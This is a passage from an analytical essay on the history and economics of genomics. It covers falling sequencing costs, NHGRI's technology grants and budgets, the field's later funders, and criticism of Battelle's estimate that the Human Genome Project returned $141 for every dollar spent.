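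For prices after 2022 we have to rely on buyers' guides and companies. *Sequencing Costs*, an online guide, lists a price of $3 per Gb for most of the best machines in August 2025. A genome at 30-fold coverage takes 90 Gb, so sequencing one would cost $270, plus the cost of preparing the DNA. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) started selling clinical-grade genome sequencing to the public for $599. In October the machine maker Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade that it said would make a $60 genome possible.

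These numbers measure different things. NHGRI warns that companies vary in what they include, and that a price can be higher or lower than the cost. Figures for the newest machines have also been lower than full costs before. In 2010, *Next Generation Sequencing*, a review of methods for studying chemical marks on DNA, gave a figure of about $10,000 for sequencing a genome on Illumina's latest machine. NHGRI's centres reported costs of $29,000 to $47,000 that year, falling to $10,500 the following July.

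### Reading millions of fragments at once

By 2004 a Sanger read of 600 to 700 bases cost about $1, and further savings were getting harder to find (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017, *DNA sequencing at 40*). Laboratories had to grow each DNA fragment in its own bacterial colony and sequence it in a separate reaction, and a machine processed 96 samples at a time.

Parallel sequencing removed these steps. The company Solexa developed the version that came to dominate. A technician breaks up the DNA, attaches short known sequences to the ends of the fragments, and spreads the fragments over a flat surface. An enzyme copies each fragment where it sits, until the surface holds millions of separate clusters, each made up of identical strands.

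The machine then washes all four bases over the surface. Each type of base carries its own coloured dye and a chemical block. The strands in a cluster take up the base that matches their next letter, and the block stops them adding another. The machine photographs the surface, records the colour of every cluster, strips off the dyes and blocks, and repeats the cycle. Sanger's altered bases stopped a strand permanently. Because Solexa's blocks come off, the machine can follow the same strand base by base instead of sorting copies by length.

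The savings come from sharing. One wash of chemicals serves every cluster, so 35 cycles on 50 million clusters produce 1.75 Gb.

However, Solexa's early reads were only about 35 bases long. Shendure and colleagues describe large genomes assembled from short reads as quite poor on average. They attribute this partly to the short reads, but more to the lack of a replacement for the maps and long clones that the project had relied on for assembly.

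With a reference sequence, a computer can look up where each read fits and list its differences from the reference, instead of assembling the reads from scratch. There are more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 bases and only about 3 billion places in the genome where one could start, so a 35-base read usually matches only one place unless it comes from a repeat. Solexa's machines read fragments from both ends, which helped place some of the ambiguous reads.

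High coverage is needed because a person's two copies of a chromosome may differ at a given base. If a laboratory reads that base only four times, there is a one in eight chance that all four reads come from the same parent's copy and the difference goes unnoticed. With 30 reads this almost never happens, and a rare misreading is easy to recognise.

Every cheap genome since has thus relied on the reference sequence the project produced. As Wetterstrand and LoTempio put it, "The $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." Short reads still miss many large rearrangements and many differences in repetitive regions. When Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand wrote their chapter, a high-quality genome assembled from long reads cost about $20,000.

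The sudden drop in NHGRI's curve also reflects when its centres changed machines. The company 454 had been selling a parallel sequencer since 2005, but NHGRI counted only Sanger costs until January 2008. The drop would look more gradual if the curve followed the best machine on the market.

### A new target: the $1,000 genome

In February 2004 NHGRI invited proposals for technology that would eventually sequence a human genome for $1,000. Maria Anderson reported in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* that sequencing a mammal's genome then cost $10 million to $50 million, and that NIH hoped to cut this by a factor of 10,000 in ten years. Scientists had discussed a $1,000 genome since at least 2001. NHGRI aimed for a $100,000 genome after about five years and a $1,000 genome five years later.

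The 1990 plan needed a capacity target as well as a target price because the project had a single sequence to finish. In 2004 there was no such sequence left. NHGRI wanted machines that any scientist could use for any purpose, so a target price suited its aim better than a target quantity.

Jeffery Schloss, who directed NHGRI's technology programme, writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the institute ran its technology grants much as it had run the project, with milestones, shared data and active management by staff. Some grants paid for smaller, more automated versions of Sanger's method. Others funded ideas that might never work, such as reading DNA as it passed through a tiny hole.

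The money, which Shendure and colleagues put at $220 million, went to more than 40 academic and 27 commercial groups. Between 2004 and 2013 NHGRI gave its sequencing centres about $1.2 billion to produce sequence, more than five times what it spent on inventing better ways to do so.

Of the 67 lead investigators Schloss counted, 35 (52 percent) had never held an NIH research grant, compared with 41 percent in the genome technology awards of 1988 to 1995. Some may have been new to NIH only because they were young, but the figures suggest that NHGRI was still finding researchers it did not usually fund.

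By NHGRI's accounting, the cost of sequencing a genome fell below $100,000 in October 2009, less than a year late. It first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, about five years late. The target did not specify what a genome should include, but the institute already had a standard way of counting costs, so the delay was easy to see.

### Grants and companies

*Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020) presents the programme as a powerful example of what well-judged funding can do. Shendure and colleagues (2017) write that it supported nearly every successful commercial machine, directly or indirectly. Many of these authors had a stake in that judgement. Schloss co-wrote both papers, and Shankar Balasubramanian, who co-wrote the 2017 review, co-founded Solexa. But *The future of sequencing* (Greenleaf and Sidow, 2014), a report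 on that year's main sequencing conference, also credits NHGRI's investments with seeding much of the progress.

"Supported" can mean very different kinds of help. Balasubramanian and David Klenerman founded Solexa in 1998, six years before NHGRI's call, and 454 released its machine about a year after the call. The grants can't explain where those machines came from, though they may have helped improve later versions.

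NHGRI deserves more credit for the machines that read long single molecules, and its help often began before 2004. Stephen Quake won a grant in 1997 to sequence single molecules, and his work led to Helicos, which began selling a machine in 2008. Pacific Biosciences grew out of a Cornell University team that watched a single enzyme copying DNA in a well too small for ordinary light to fill. It received a small-business grant, then money from the $1,000 genome programme, and began selling its machine in 2011.

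Oxford Nanopore received nothing directly from NHGRI, but it licensed inventions from several of the institute's grantees. Its machines pull a strand of DNA through a tiny hole and infer the bases from changes in an electric current. David Deamer and Daniel Branton, who had the idea in 1989, won their first NHGRI grant for it in 1995. According to Schloss's dates, the first commercial machine came twenty years after that grant.

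Private funding turned these ideas into competing products. During the project, Applied Biosystems had few competitors. After 2005, at least half a dozen companies competed, and larger firms bought several of them. Roche bought 454, Illumina bought Solexa, and Applied Biosystems bought Agencourt. In 2008, Baylor used 454's machines to sequence James Watson's genome in two months for less than $1 million, according to *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome*.

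Roche, Applied Biosystems and Helicos gave up on their machines, which left Illumina dominant, and the cost of sequencing a genome fell by less than a third between April 2012 and April 2015. The lack of competition was probably part of the reason for this slow decline. But the next big drop, from $4,211 to $1,363 in a single quarter of 2015, came when Illumina introduced a system that ran many machines side by side with largely unchanged chemistry. Illumina still had reasons to cut its prices, since cheaper genomes brought in projects that nobody could have afforded before.

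### What a smaller budget bought

NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres peaked at $199.3 million in 2002 and had fallen to $60 million by 2020. The two cost figures for 2002 average $65.8 million a genome, so that year's budget would have bought three genomes. In 2020 the average was $637, so the smaller budget would have bought about 94,000.

The real output was lower because the budget also covers work that the cost figure excludes. In the year to March 2003, the centres produced about 42,000 Mb, enough for 2.3 human genomes at 6-fold coverage. In the year to November 2020, they produced about 4.3 billion Mb, roughly 100,000 times as much, for less than a third of the money. That was enough for about 47,500 genomes at 30-fold coverage.

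### Questions that became affordable

Scientists usually wanted more sequence than they could pay for, so they designed each new project to need less of it. The International HapMap Project, which started in 2002 to catalogue common genetic differences between people, sampled more than 250 people. Sequencing all of their genomes in full would have cost over $2.5 billion, so laboratories sequenced selected parts of the genome to find places where people differ, then tested more people at only those places.

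Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together in blocks, so one variant in a block predicts many of the others. A chip can therefore survey a genome by testing only a sample of positions. Such chips now test nearly two million positions for about $50, and researchers have used them to link more than 70,000 variants to diseases and other traits.

Comparing species cost less per genome if the species were well chosen. In 2001 NHGRI invited proposals to sequence a second fruit fly, almost entirely to compare it with the first, at an expected cost of $5 million. Many mammals came next, often at only 2-fold coverage, which was enough to find stretches that evolution had preserved. These comparisons gave biologists evidence they had lacked in 1990 about which non-coding DNA might matter. Biologists could also look for the genes needed to grow a flagellum, the whip-like tail some cells swim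 with, by comparing species that have one with species that don't.

Sequencing a small species did not keep a large centre busy for the length of a grant, and the scientists with the best questions often knew little about sequencing. NHGRI therefore began funding general sequencing capacity instead of single projects, and asked outside scientists to help choose what to sequence. The centres eventually completed more than 250 of these projects.

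The 1000 Genomes Project began in 2008 to find rarer human variants than the HapMap had. Sequencing one person at full coverage then cost $250,000 to $500,000, so a thousand people would have cost at least $250 million. NHGRI's centres had $123 million that year for all their work. The project tried about 7-fold coverage instead, and also sequenced exomes, the protein-coding parts of the genome. Isolating the coding DNA takes extra laboratory work, so an exome still costs between a seventh and a third as much as a whole genome.

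Exomes were especially useful for studying diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. In 2010 researchers showed that they could find such a gene by comparing the exomes of a few patients with those of healthy people and looking for damaging variants that only the patients shared. Laboratories no longer needed to study large families or spend years searching along a chromosome.

Cancer researchers had to sequence at least two samples per patient, comparing the tumour with healthy tissue to see which mutations were new. The Cancer Genome Atlas, which NHGRI and the National Cancer Institute set up at the end of 2005, started with selected genes and moved on to exomes as prices fell. In the third quarter of 2009, cancer accounted for 82 percent of the NHGRI centres' output. The atlas helped identify nearly 300 genes that drive cancers. Because parallel machines read many separate molecules,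 researchers could also estimate what share of a tumour's cells carried each mutation.

Parallel machines also turned out to be useful for counting DNA fragments, and this may have done more to spread the machines than genome sequencing did. A biologist can measure how active each gene is in a cell by copying the cell's RNA into DNA, reading millions of fragments, and counting how many came from each gene. Prenatal tests count fragments of DNA in a pregnant woman's blood. If a tenth of them come from a fetus with three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, that chromosome contributes 5 percent more fragments than usual. Short reads are enough for counting if a reference sequence shows where each one came from.

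Once sequencing a genome cost about $1,000, large studies of common diseases became possible. Two NIH programmes together aimed to sequence 300,000 whole genomes and 250,000 exomes. By then, interpreting a genome was often a bigger obstacle than the cost of sequencing it. Most of the variants behind a common disease have small effects and lie outside the coding regions, which makes it hard to tell which genes they act on.

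### Would the cost have fallen anyway?

Cheaper computing was probably not the main reason sequencing costs fell. Parallel machines did depend on digital imaging and on fast software to place the reads, but sequencing costs did not closely follow the cost of computing. They fell more than 900-fold in the four years after October 2007, when Moore's law would have given a fourfold drop. After that, they fell more slowly than Moore's law would predict, even though computers kept improving. This weakens the argument that better computers and cameras, along with investors looking for the next Applied Biosystems, would have made sequencing cheap without NHGRI.

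The argument about investors is stronger. *Next-Generation Sequencing* (2024), a law review article, notes that researchers were already pursuing the new methods by the time the project ended, and Schloss and colleagues agree that companies were among them. Solexa had been working on its method for years. The $1,000 genome grants probably brought better machines sooner, but parallel sequencing would very likely have reached the market without the grants. Long-read sequencing is different, since few investors would have waited twenty years for nanopores, but it did little to lower NHGRI's cost curve.

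Companies would have found it much harder to make sequencing cheaper without the project. Its sequencing centres were experienced customers with large budgets, and its reference sequence made reads as short as 35 bases worth buying. Celera also had a human sequence, but if a start-up had relied on it, customers would have had to pay for Celera's database before they could use the start-up's machine.

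## Who took over the cost of genomics, and does the field now sustain itself?

NHGRI was created to deliver one product, but its funding continued after it had done so. Its budget rose from $465.0 million in 2003 to $490.5 million the next year, and to $663.2 million in 2026. The cost of research rose faster. The National Cancer Institute calculated that it took $8.21 billion in 2023 to buy the research that $4.59 billion had bought in 2003. At that rate, NHGRI needed about $832 million in 2023 to match the purchasing power of its 2003 budget. It had $660.5 million, about a fifth less.

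NHGRI's funding also grew more slowly than NIH's as a whole. NIH's total funding rose by 75 percent between 2003 and 2026, from $27.2 billion to $47.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), while NHGRI's rose by 43 percent. Sequencing had become so cheap that NHGRI could still buy far more data than before, but others now pay for much of the sequencing that scientists and doctors do.

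### A slow handover

The table shows how NHGRI spent its money, in millions of dollars. The figures come from NHGRI's funding history and its budget request to Congress, *Congressional Justification FY 2025*. The 2011 figures are estimates.

| | 2003 | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research project grants | 114.1 | 176.1 | 324.2 |
| Research centres | 214.5 | 199.3 | 7.7 |
| Other research awards | 12.3 | 2.6 | 113.7 |
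| Training | 7.2 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Contracts | 12.8 | 16.2 | 26.4 |
| NHGRI's own laboratories | 92.2 | 108.0 | 134.7 |
| Management | 11.9 | 23.6 | 44.5 |
| Total | 465.0 | 534.0 | 660.5 |

Research centres received 46 percent of the budget in 2003 but only about 1 percent by 2023, when almost half went to project grants. Some of that change is probably relabelling, since "other research awards" grew enormously after 2011. But even combined, funding for research centres and "other research awards" fell from $226.8 million to $121.3 million.

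The centres kept this funding after the project ended. From 2004 to 2011 they received between $189 million and $219 million a year, close to what they had received at the project's peak. During those eight years the first parallel sequencing machines went on sale, and the centres bought them. Without this steady funding, the makers of the new machines would have had to find their first large customers elsewhere.

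### Other public funders

Genomics found new funders most easily by becoming useful to other parts of NIH. The National Cancer Institute shared the cost of The Cancer Genome Atlas, and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute pays for a large programme of whole-genome sequencing in heart and lung disease. These institutes exist to study diseases, so they can justify sequencing as a way to do that.

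All of Us, an NIH programme that aims to collect health and genetic data from at least a million Americans, also has its own budget. Its 2026 data release covers more than 751,000 people, according to *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026), a presentation by NHGRI's acting director. More than 400,000 of those people have had their whole genomes sequenced.

The success of All of Us hasn't secured its funding. A 2016 law set aside money for the Precision Medicine Initiative, which includes All of Us, and fixed the yearly amounts for ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the yearly amount peaked at $419 million in 2023, then fell to $36 million in 2025 and $31 million in 2026, the last year on the schedule. All of Us also gets some money from NIH's regular budget, so its total funding fell less steeply. Its data releases are still growing partly because the programme recruited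 many of its volunteers when it had more money.

In Britain, some of the cost moved from research budgets to the health service. The government set up the company Genomics England in 2013 to sequence 100,000 genomes from patients with cancer or rare diseases and their relatives. It reached that number in 2018, and the National Health Service began to offer whole-genome sequencing as a routine test for some conditions. Taxpayers still pay, but a hospital can order a test to diagnose a child without having to justify it to a research panel.

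UK Biobank holds health records and samples from 500,000 volunteers. Sequencing all their genomes cost about £200 million. The British government's research agency and the Wellcome Trust paid half, and four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid the other half. In return, the companies got access to the data nine months before other researchers.

This nine-month head start is close to what Celera sold, which was early access to data that others would get later. But UK Biobank fixed the length of the head start in advance and kept control of the data. Williams's findings on Celera's genes suggest that even nine months does some harm to research. Still, the drug companies contributed about £100 million to a resource that thousands of academics now use, which seems a good trade.

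### Patients, insurers and drug companies

Hospitals and insurers were slower to pay than research funders because they wanted evidence that a test would change a patient's treatment. In March 2018, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, agreed to cover sequencing tests nationwide for patients with advanced cancer. It paid $3,500 for one test that reads about 300 genes, roughly three times what NHGRI's centres were then spending to sequence a whole genome. Most of the price covers work that NHGRI's figure leaves out, such as interpreting the result and proving to regulators that the test is reliable. A testing company can therefore make money even when sequencing itself is cheap.

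Prenatal tests created another large market. Each pregnancy requires new samples, and a cancer patient may need several tests as a tumour changes.

Illumina took in about $4.4 billion in 2024, more than six times NHGRI's budget. Clinical laboratories bought more than half of the chemicals it sold for its sequencing machines. The rest went mainly to researchers, many of whom paid with government grants, so not all of Illumina's revenue reflects private demand.

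Drug companies pay for genomics because they hope people's natural genetic differences will show which proteins are worth targeting. If people born with a weak version of a gene have fewer heart attacks, a drug that blocks that gene's protein might prevent heart attacks in others. In 2012 Amgen bought the Icelandic company deCODE genetics for this kind of work, three years after deCODE went bankrupt trying to fund itself from its own discoveries and tests.

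Other companies have also failed, with different implications for demand. 23andMe sold chip-based tests of ancestry and health risks directly to the public. About 15 million people bought one, but a person's genome doesn't change, so few had any reason to buy another. GSK invested $300 million in 2018, partly to search the company's data for drug targets, but that income did not make up for falling sales. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought it for $305 million.

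Invitae sold tests for inherited diseases through doctors. Demand was strong, but the company borrowed heavily, spent more on growth than it earned, and filed for bankruptcy in February 2024. Labcorp, a large testing company, bought the business and kept selling the tests. Invitae's failure is weak evidence against medical demand, while 23andMe's failure is better evidence that curiosity alone won't support a company, let alone a field.

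### Why did the field outlast the project?

One explanation is that the project had a permanent institute behind it. NHGRI had its own appropriation and no closing date. In April 2003, the month the project ended, NHGRI published a new plan for applying genomics to biology, health and society. The plan drew on advice from a couple of hundred people, according to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, and many of them could hope to apply for the resulting grants. The institute issued another plan in 2011 and a third in 2020, after more than 50 consultation events.

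The budget figures support this explanation for the first decade. Research centres kept their money, and NHGRI's funding held up in nominal dollars while NIH's purchasing power fell. The explanation fits later years less well, because NHGRI's real budget was smaller than in 2003 and the field was much larger.

Another explanation is that public data turned biologists everywhere into users. Companies used the public catalogues of human variation to make cheap testing chips, which let disease researchers compare thousands of patients with healthy people without owning a sequencing machine. When the project ended, nobody had published a study of this kind. NHGRI's *The 10-year anniversary of the Human Genome Project* (2013) reports more than 1,400 publications describing successful ones ten years later.

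Williams found that Celera's restrictions held back research and testing, which is stronger evidence that free data helped bring in users. But free data doesn't explain who paid, and it creates a funding problem because researchers who use a free database contribute nothing to its upkeep.

The project also left behind trained people and large sequencing centres. NHGRI's formal training programmes can't have supplied many of these people, because they funded only 155 full-time positions in 2003 and at most 172 in any year between 1990 and 2011. That was far short of the 600 trainees that NIH and DOE had hoped for in 1990. More people probably learned the work in the centres, or in ordinary laboratories once machines became affordable.

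Trained staff made genomics easier to continue, but without new funding they would have had to find other work. Guyer and colleagues recall that young scientists joined the project despite warnings that it was a dangerous career move, since nobody could promise that the money would last. Many of them were able to stay because NHGRI kept funding the centres, and companies later needed the same skills.

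After the project ended, NHGRI and the free data kept genomics going until there was something that hospitals wanted to buy. Buyers outside research came later. Prenatal sequencing tests went on sale in 2011, and Medicare issued its national coverage decision on cancer sequencing in 2018. These buyers are the best explanation of why the field could now survive a long fall in research funding.

### Genomics as a repertoire

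In *Repertoires: How to Transform a Project into a Research Community* (2015), the philosophers of science Sabina Leonelli and Rachel Ankeny ask more generally why some short collaborations turn into stable communities while others break up when the grant ends. They call what lasts a *repertoire*, a set of skills, materials, institutions, habits and ways of raising money that fit together and that other groups can use to study new questions.

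They argue that a project is more likely to leave a lasting community if its members look after these practical and social arrangements as well as the research question. They contrast this with Thomas Kuhn's picture of science, in which a shared theory holds a community together and a new theory transforms it. Genomics fits their account better than Kuhn's, because the project changed how biologists organised and paid for their work without overturning the theory of the gene.

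Many parts of that repertoire began as solutions to practical problems. These include the shared markers, the 24-hour rule for releasing data, the common way of counting finished bases and NIH's special review panels. Guyer and colleagues also recall that human geneticists competed fiercely before the project and learned to cooperate by making the genetic map, though they still had to compete for their next grants.

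Later projects could copy these arrangements without debating them again. The 1000 Genomes Project and The Cancer Genome Atlas had different scientific aims, but both used large centres, common standards and shared databases. When British funders and drug companies sequenced the UK Biobank volunteers, they could likewise hire experienced centres.

The idea of a repertoire is useful because it connects explanations that might look like rivals. A permanent institute helped keep the rules in force, and the rules produced the data that attracted users. But the idea is so broad that almost anything that survived can count as part of the repertoire, so it's hard to say what evidence would prove the account wrong. Shared habits also don't provide money for salaries. Leonelli and Ankeny include ways of getting money in their definition, but this doesn't settle which funders would stay if one of them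 withdrew.

### The attempt to merge NHGRI

The second Trump administration came close to testing whether the field can sustain itself. NHGRI's director, Eric Green, had to leave in mid-March 2025 after NIH declined to renew his contract. Two weeks later his stand-in, Vence Bonham, told staff that he had been unexpectedly put on leave, according to Fierce Biotech's *After Eric Green's exit* (2025). On 1 April the government laid off 1,200 NIH employees. It wanted to centralise purchasing, personnel and communications, which each institute had handled itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Gets Institute, Center Acting Directors After Mass Layoffs* (2025).

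The administration then proposed to cut NIH's funding for 2026 by about 41 percent, to $27.9 billion. It wanted to close four institutes and centres, combine 19 others into eight, and cut the funding of each of the eight by 21 to 44 percent. The plan would have merged NHGRI into the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, as NHGRI noted on its website. NIH had moved the genome programme out of that institute in 1988.

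Congress refused, and instead gave NIH 1 percent more than in 2025 and kept the existing institutes. For 2027 the administration asked for a smaller NIH cut, to $41 billion, and proposed closing three institutes and centres. This time it proposed keeping NHGRI separate, with a budget of $620 million, a cut of 6.5 percent. In August 2026 NIH named Judy Cho, a geneticist who studies bowel disease, as NHGRI's new director (NIH, 2026). She was due to start on 23 August, about seventeen months after Green left.

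Genomics did not collapse in those months, but this is only a partial test of whether the field can sustain itself, because Congress never took the money away. The episode does show that NHGRI's separate budget protected genomics from competing claims on money within NIH better than it protected the institute from a president. Congress had to provide that second protection, and it did so as part of protecting all of NIH.

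The Broad Institute, which took over the Whitehead's sequencing centre in 2004, laid off 75 people in June 2025 because it expected federal cuts. The Tech's *The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard lays off 75 employees* (2025) reports that 53 of them were administrators. The other 22 worked in drug discovery or in the group that builds biomedical data software used by many other researchers.

American academics, unsure of their NIH grants, bought less from Illumina in 2025, while the company's sales to clinical laboratories kept growing. This suggests that research funding was not the main support for the whole industry.

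The episode also shows that the field's security depends on whether its funders make decisions independently, as well as on how many there are. American genomics has several public funders, including NHGRI, the cancer institute, the heart institute and All of Us, but they all depend on Congress and a president's budget. The 2026 proposal would have cut nearly all of them at once. Wellcome, foreign governments, insurers and drug companies offer more protection because they make their decisions separately.

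Green's own next job illustrates the strength of private demand. MedTech Dive reports that he became chief medical officer of Illumina.

### What still needs grants

Some of the most widely used parts of genomics, such as the human reference sequence, have no obvious buyer. Nearly every laboratory that reads short fragments of DNA needs the reference, and so does every company that sells machines to those laboratories. NHGRI pays to correct it and to add sequences from more varied populations. If a company paid instead, its competitors would benefit equally unless it restricted access, as Celera had done, so each user would rather let someone else pay.

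Databases have the same difficulty, and they need funding for as long as they run. NHGRI helps pay for databases whose staff read new papers on the mouse, the fruit fly, the worm and other laboratory species and link the findings to genes. In May 2025, during a dispute with Harvard University, the federal government cancelled a Harvard grant that supported FlyBase, the fruit fly database. The dispute had nothing to do with FlyBase or fruit fly genetics, but FlyBase had to lay off staff and ask its users for contributions.

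A database can sometimes find other income. When the National Science Foundation phased out its support for the main database on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that many biologists study, the curators started a non-profit company and sold subscriptions to universities, companies and countries. This kept the database running, but laboratories that could not subscribe had to wait a year for new data to become free. Subscriptions would be a poor way to fund the human reference, because a delay would affect far more people.

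Research on ethics is even less likely to attract customers, because its findings may be a reason to sell fewer tests or share less data. NHGRI still spends about 5 percent of its research budget on ethics, and by 2013 it had invested some $300 million in nearly 500 projects. The institute says the debates these projects encouraged helped persuade Congress to pass a law against genetic discrimination in 2008. Drug and testing companies might pay for advice on following such a law, but they have less reason to fund research on whether it is strict enough.

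Companies fund some of the work on new methods. Illumina and its competitors have paid for years to improve machines they can sell, but they are less likely to support an idea such as nanopore sequencing for the two decades it took to reach the market. NHGRI's 2025 budget request included about $17 million for small businesses, which can bring some promising ideas closer to a product, but those ideas usually need academic grants first.

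Genomics as a whole now sustains itself. It has kept its people and users for more than twenty years after the project, and its income comes from several countries and from buyers who don't depend on research grants. Cancer and prenatal testing, sequencing-machine manufacturing, and sequencing for drug discovery would probably continue without NHGRI. Large population studies are less secure, because drug companies will share the cost but have usually relied on governments and charities to recruit volunteers and keep records. The reference sequence, most public databases, ethics research and the earliest work on new methods do not sustain themselves. If NHGRI closed, hospitals could still sequence their patients, but another public body or charity would have to take over the resources they use to interpret the results.

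## How much of the growth did the project cause, and did it deliver the promised benefits?

The project delivered the genome sequence and far exceeded some of its less noticed targets. Its last plan called for mapping 100,000 places where people's DNA differs by a single letter. By February 2003, laboratories had mapped 3.7 million, according to NHGRI and DOE.

It is harder to say whether medicine improved as promised, or how much of genomics would have existed without the project. Supporters have often answered the second question with one figure, a return of $141 for every dollar spent.

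### Where the $141 came from

The figure comes from a report by Battelle (2011), a research organisation in Ohio. The report was paid for by the foundation of Life Technologies, which sold sequencing machines under the Applied Biosystems name. President Obama cited the report in his 2013 State of the Union address. Levitan (2015) pointed out in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* that he used the figure again in January 2015, after Battelle had revised it.

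Battelle estimated that genomics generated $796 billion of economic output in the United States between 1988 and 2010. It divided that by the project's federal cost, $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, to get a ratio of about 140. People often quote the $796 billion beside the unadjusted cost of $3.8 billion, which would give a ratio of more than 200. The table shows where the output came from, in billions of 2010 dollars.

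| Source | Direct output | With knock-on spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project, 1988–2003 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 2% |
| Later federal genomics research, 2004–2010 | 7.2 | 21.5 | 3% |
| Genomics companies and drug research, 1993–2010 | 252.0 | 757.9 | 95% |
| Total | 264.8 | 796.3 | |

Battelle calculated the knock-on spending with an input-output model, which is essentially a large table of what each industry buys from the others. In 2003, for example, the project spent $553 million in 2010 dollars. Using the model, Battelle added $371 million of sales by suppliers and $725 million of sales to households that earned wages from this work, for a total of about three times the original spending.

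A model of this kind counts spending regardless of what it achieves. If the sequencing centres had spent the same money and sequenced nothing, the project's figure in the table would still be $16.8 billion. The economist Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University told Drake, in *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, that Battelle's work was conventional and reasonably done but made little economic sense. He said of the scientists' salaries, "Those aren't the benefits, those are the costs of sequencing the genome."

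A return on investment should also exclude whatever would have happened without the investment. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote Battelle's report, conceded that the team had not considered what else the money could have done. Battelle credited the project with the entire output of the companies it counted, although many of them were already in business. By its figures, genomics companies employed 15,254 people in 1993, when hardly anyone was sequencing human DNA on a large scale. That is 41 percent of the 37,200 they employed in 2010. Battelle tried to include only companies whose work the genome sequence had influenced, but a company can benefit from the sequence without owing all its sales to it.

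Nobody knew how much of drug companies' research was genomic, so Battelle assumed that the share rose steadily from 3 percent in 2000 to 20 percent in 2010. It therefore counted $9.1 billion of drug research as genomics in 2010, more than two-fifths of the genomics industry's direct output that year.

The $5.6 billion also understates the cost of producing this output. It covers spending only to 2003, while the output is counted to 2010, and it leaves out private investors and other countries. In 2003 the European Commission spent $459 million on genomics and the Wellcome Trust $194 million, according to the world survey *Genomics Research*. NHGRI and the National Cancer Institute together spent $562 million.

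### The revision of 2013

Battelle (2013) updated its estimate for United for Medical Research, a coalition that campaigns for more NIH funding. Total output had risen to $966 billion. Battelle gave two ratios of output to spending: 178 to 1 counting only the project's cost, and 65 to 1 counting all federal spending on related genomics through 2012.

Battelle also published value added, which avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose a company sells $40 of chemicals to a laboratory, which uses them to produce $100 of sequence. Their combined output is $140, but the value added is at most $100, because the price of the sequence already includes the chemicals. The first row below gives Battelle's ratios, and the others are calculated from its totals.

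| What counts as the benefit | Total, 1988–2012 (2012 dollars) | Per dollar spent on the project | Per dollar of all federal genomics spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, with knock-on spending | $966 billion | 178 | 65 |
| Value added, with knock-on spending | $462 billion | 85 | 32 |
| Value added by genomics alone | $117 billion | 22 | 8 |

Even the 8 to 1 ratio is not a return on investment, because value added includes wages, and most of the workers would have had other jobs. But none of these figures includes the value of better health to patients. Critics quoted in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* (Cossins, 2013) thought the project's effect on health was the right measure.

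The economist Julia Lane was harsher in Boston.com's *Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?* (2013). She asked why the government would invest in anything else if the figure were true, and worried that it taught the public to see science as a slot machine.

Tripp and Grueber later wrote a successor, *The Economic Impact and Functional Applications of Human Genetics and Genomics* (2021), for the American Society of Human Genetics. It put the contribution of human genetics and genomics to the American economy at $265 billion in 2019, about five times as much as a decade earlier, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. Studies like these give a rough idea of how large the industry is, but they can't show how much of it the project caused.

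### What would have happened without the project?

When Battelle put this question to leaders in the field, one overstated the project's role by replying that "the industry would not exist" without it. Applied Biosystems was selling automated sequencing machines before the project formally began, and Incyte and Human Genome Sciences raised private money to collect gene fragments years before Celera's launch in 1998.

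Individual scientists outside the project also went on sequencing human DNA, as Bernard Davis had predicted in 1990. The historical study *The Human Genome Project as a Singular Episode* examines publications that described human DNA sequences between 1985 and 2005. These publications came from a great many institutions, only a few of which belonged to the project. But individual scientists mostly sequenced what they needed for their own research, and nobody was responsible for sequencing the rest.

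A company might have done so, but Celera is weak evidence of what would have happened without the project, because it relied on machines that public grants had helped to develop. Without a public competitor, Celera's restrictions could have lasted much longer than two years, and Williams found that even the short-lived ones held back research.

Without the project, a human draft would most likely still have appeared sometime in the 2000s, but a free and finished sequence would have arrived several years later than it did. If so, the project's main economic effect was to bring genomics forward, and its benefit is the value of that head start, not of everything the industry has produced since. Battelle put the value added by genomics at $9.2 billion in 2012. At that rate, a five-year head start would be worth $46 billion, minus what the same people would have produced elsewhere.

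Good management, as well as money, may have contributed to the growth. Researchers at Northwestern and a former NHGRI historian used software to analyse thousands of documents from the institute's archive. They found that the institute's leaders had helped solve technical problems, brought scientists together and kept experienced staff from one project to the next. Northwestern University's *Digital archive reveals how NIH built the field of genomics* (2026) goes further and says that none of the advances would have been possible without these leaders. An agency's own archive is weak evidence for that claim because, although it documents well what the staff did, it reveals little about what others would have done in their absence.

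### What a good causal study would compare

To measure how much growth the project caused, a researcher needs to compare genes that were sequenced with similar genes that were not, or that were sequenced later. The project allows some of these comparisons because it finished chromosomes at different times. Chromosome 22 was finished in 1999, and others took years longer. If research on chromosome 22's genes grew sooner than research on similar genes on chromosomes finished later, the sequence was probably the reason.

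Like Williams, the researcher would have to account for laboratories choosing important regions early. The study would also miss any benefit that reached all genes equally, such as cheaper machines and trained staff. Measuring those benefits would require comparing genomics with a similar field that never had a funding surge, and there is no obvious candidate.

The closest thing to a good study is *Charted Territory* (Kao, 2023), which concerns a later set of maps. It linked 168 large studies that catalogued mutations in tumours to clinical trials between 2004 and 2016. Many of the studies covered every gene, not just those that already looked promising. The paper compared trials for each gene-cancer pair before and after a study reported a mutation there, using other pairs as controls.

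Companies invested 66 percent more in trials after a mutation became public. They were also quicker to drop weak drugs and more likely to continue with good ones. In 2011, for example, The Cancer Genome Atlas reported mutations in the BRCA genes in ovarian tumours. Some companies were already testing drugs against breast cancers with the same mutations, so they could try those drugs on ovarian cancer too.

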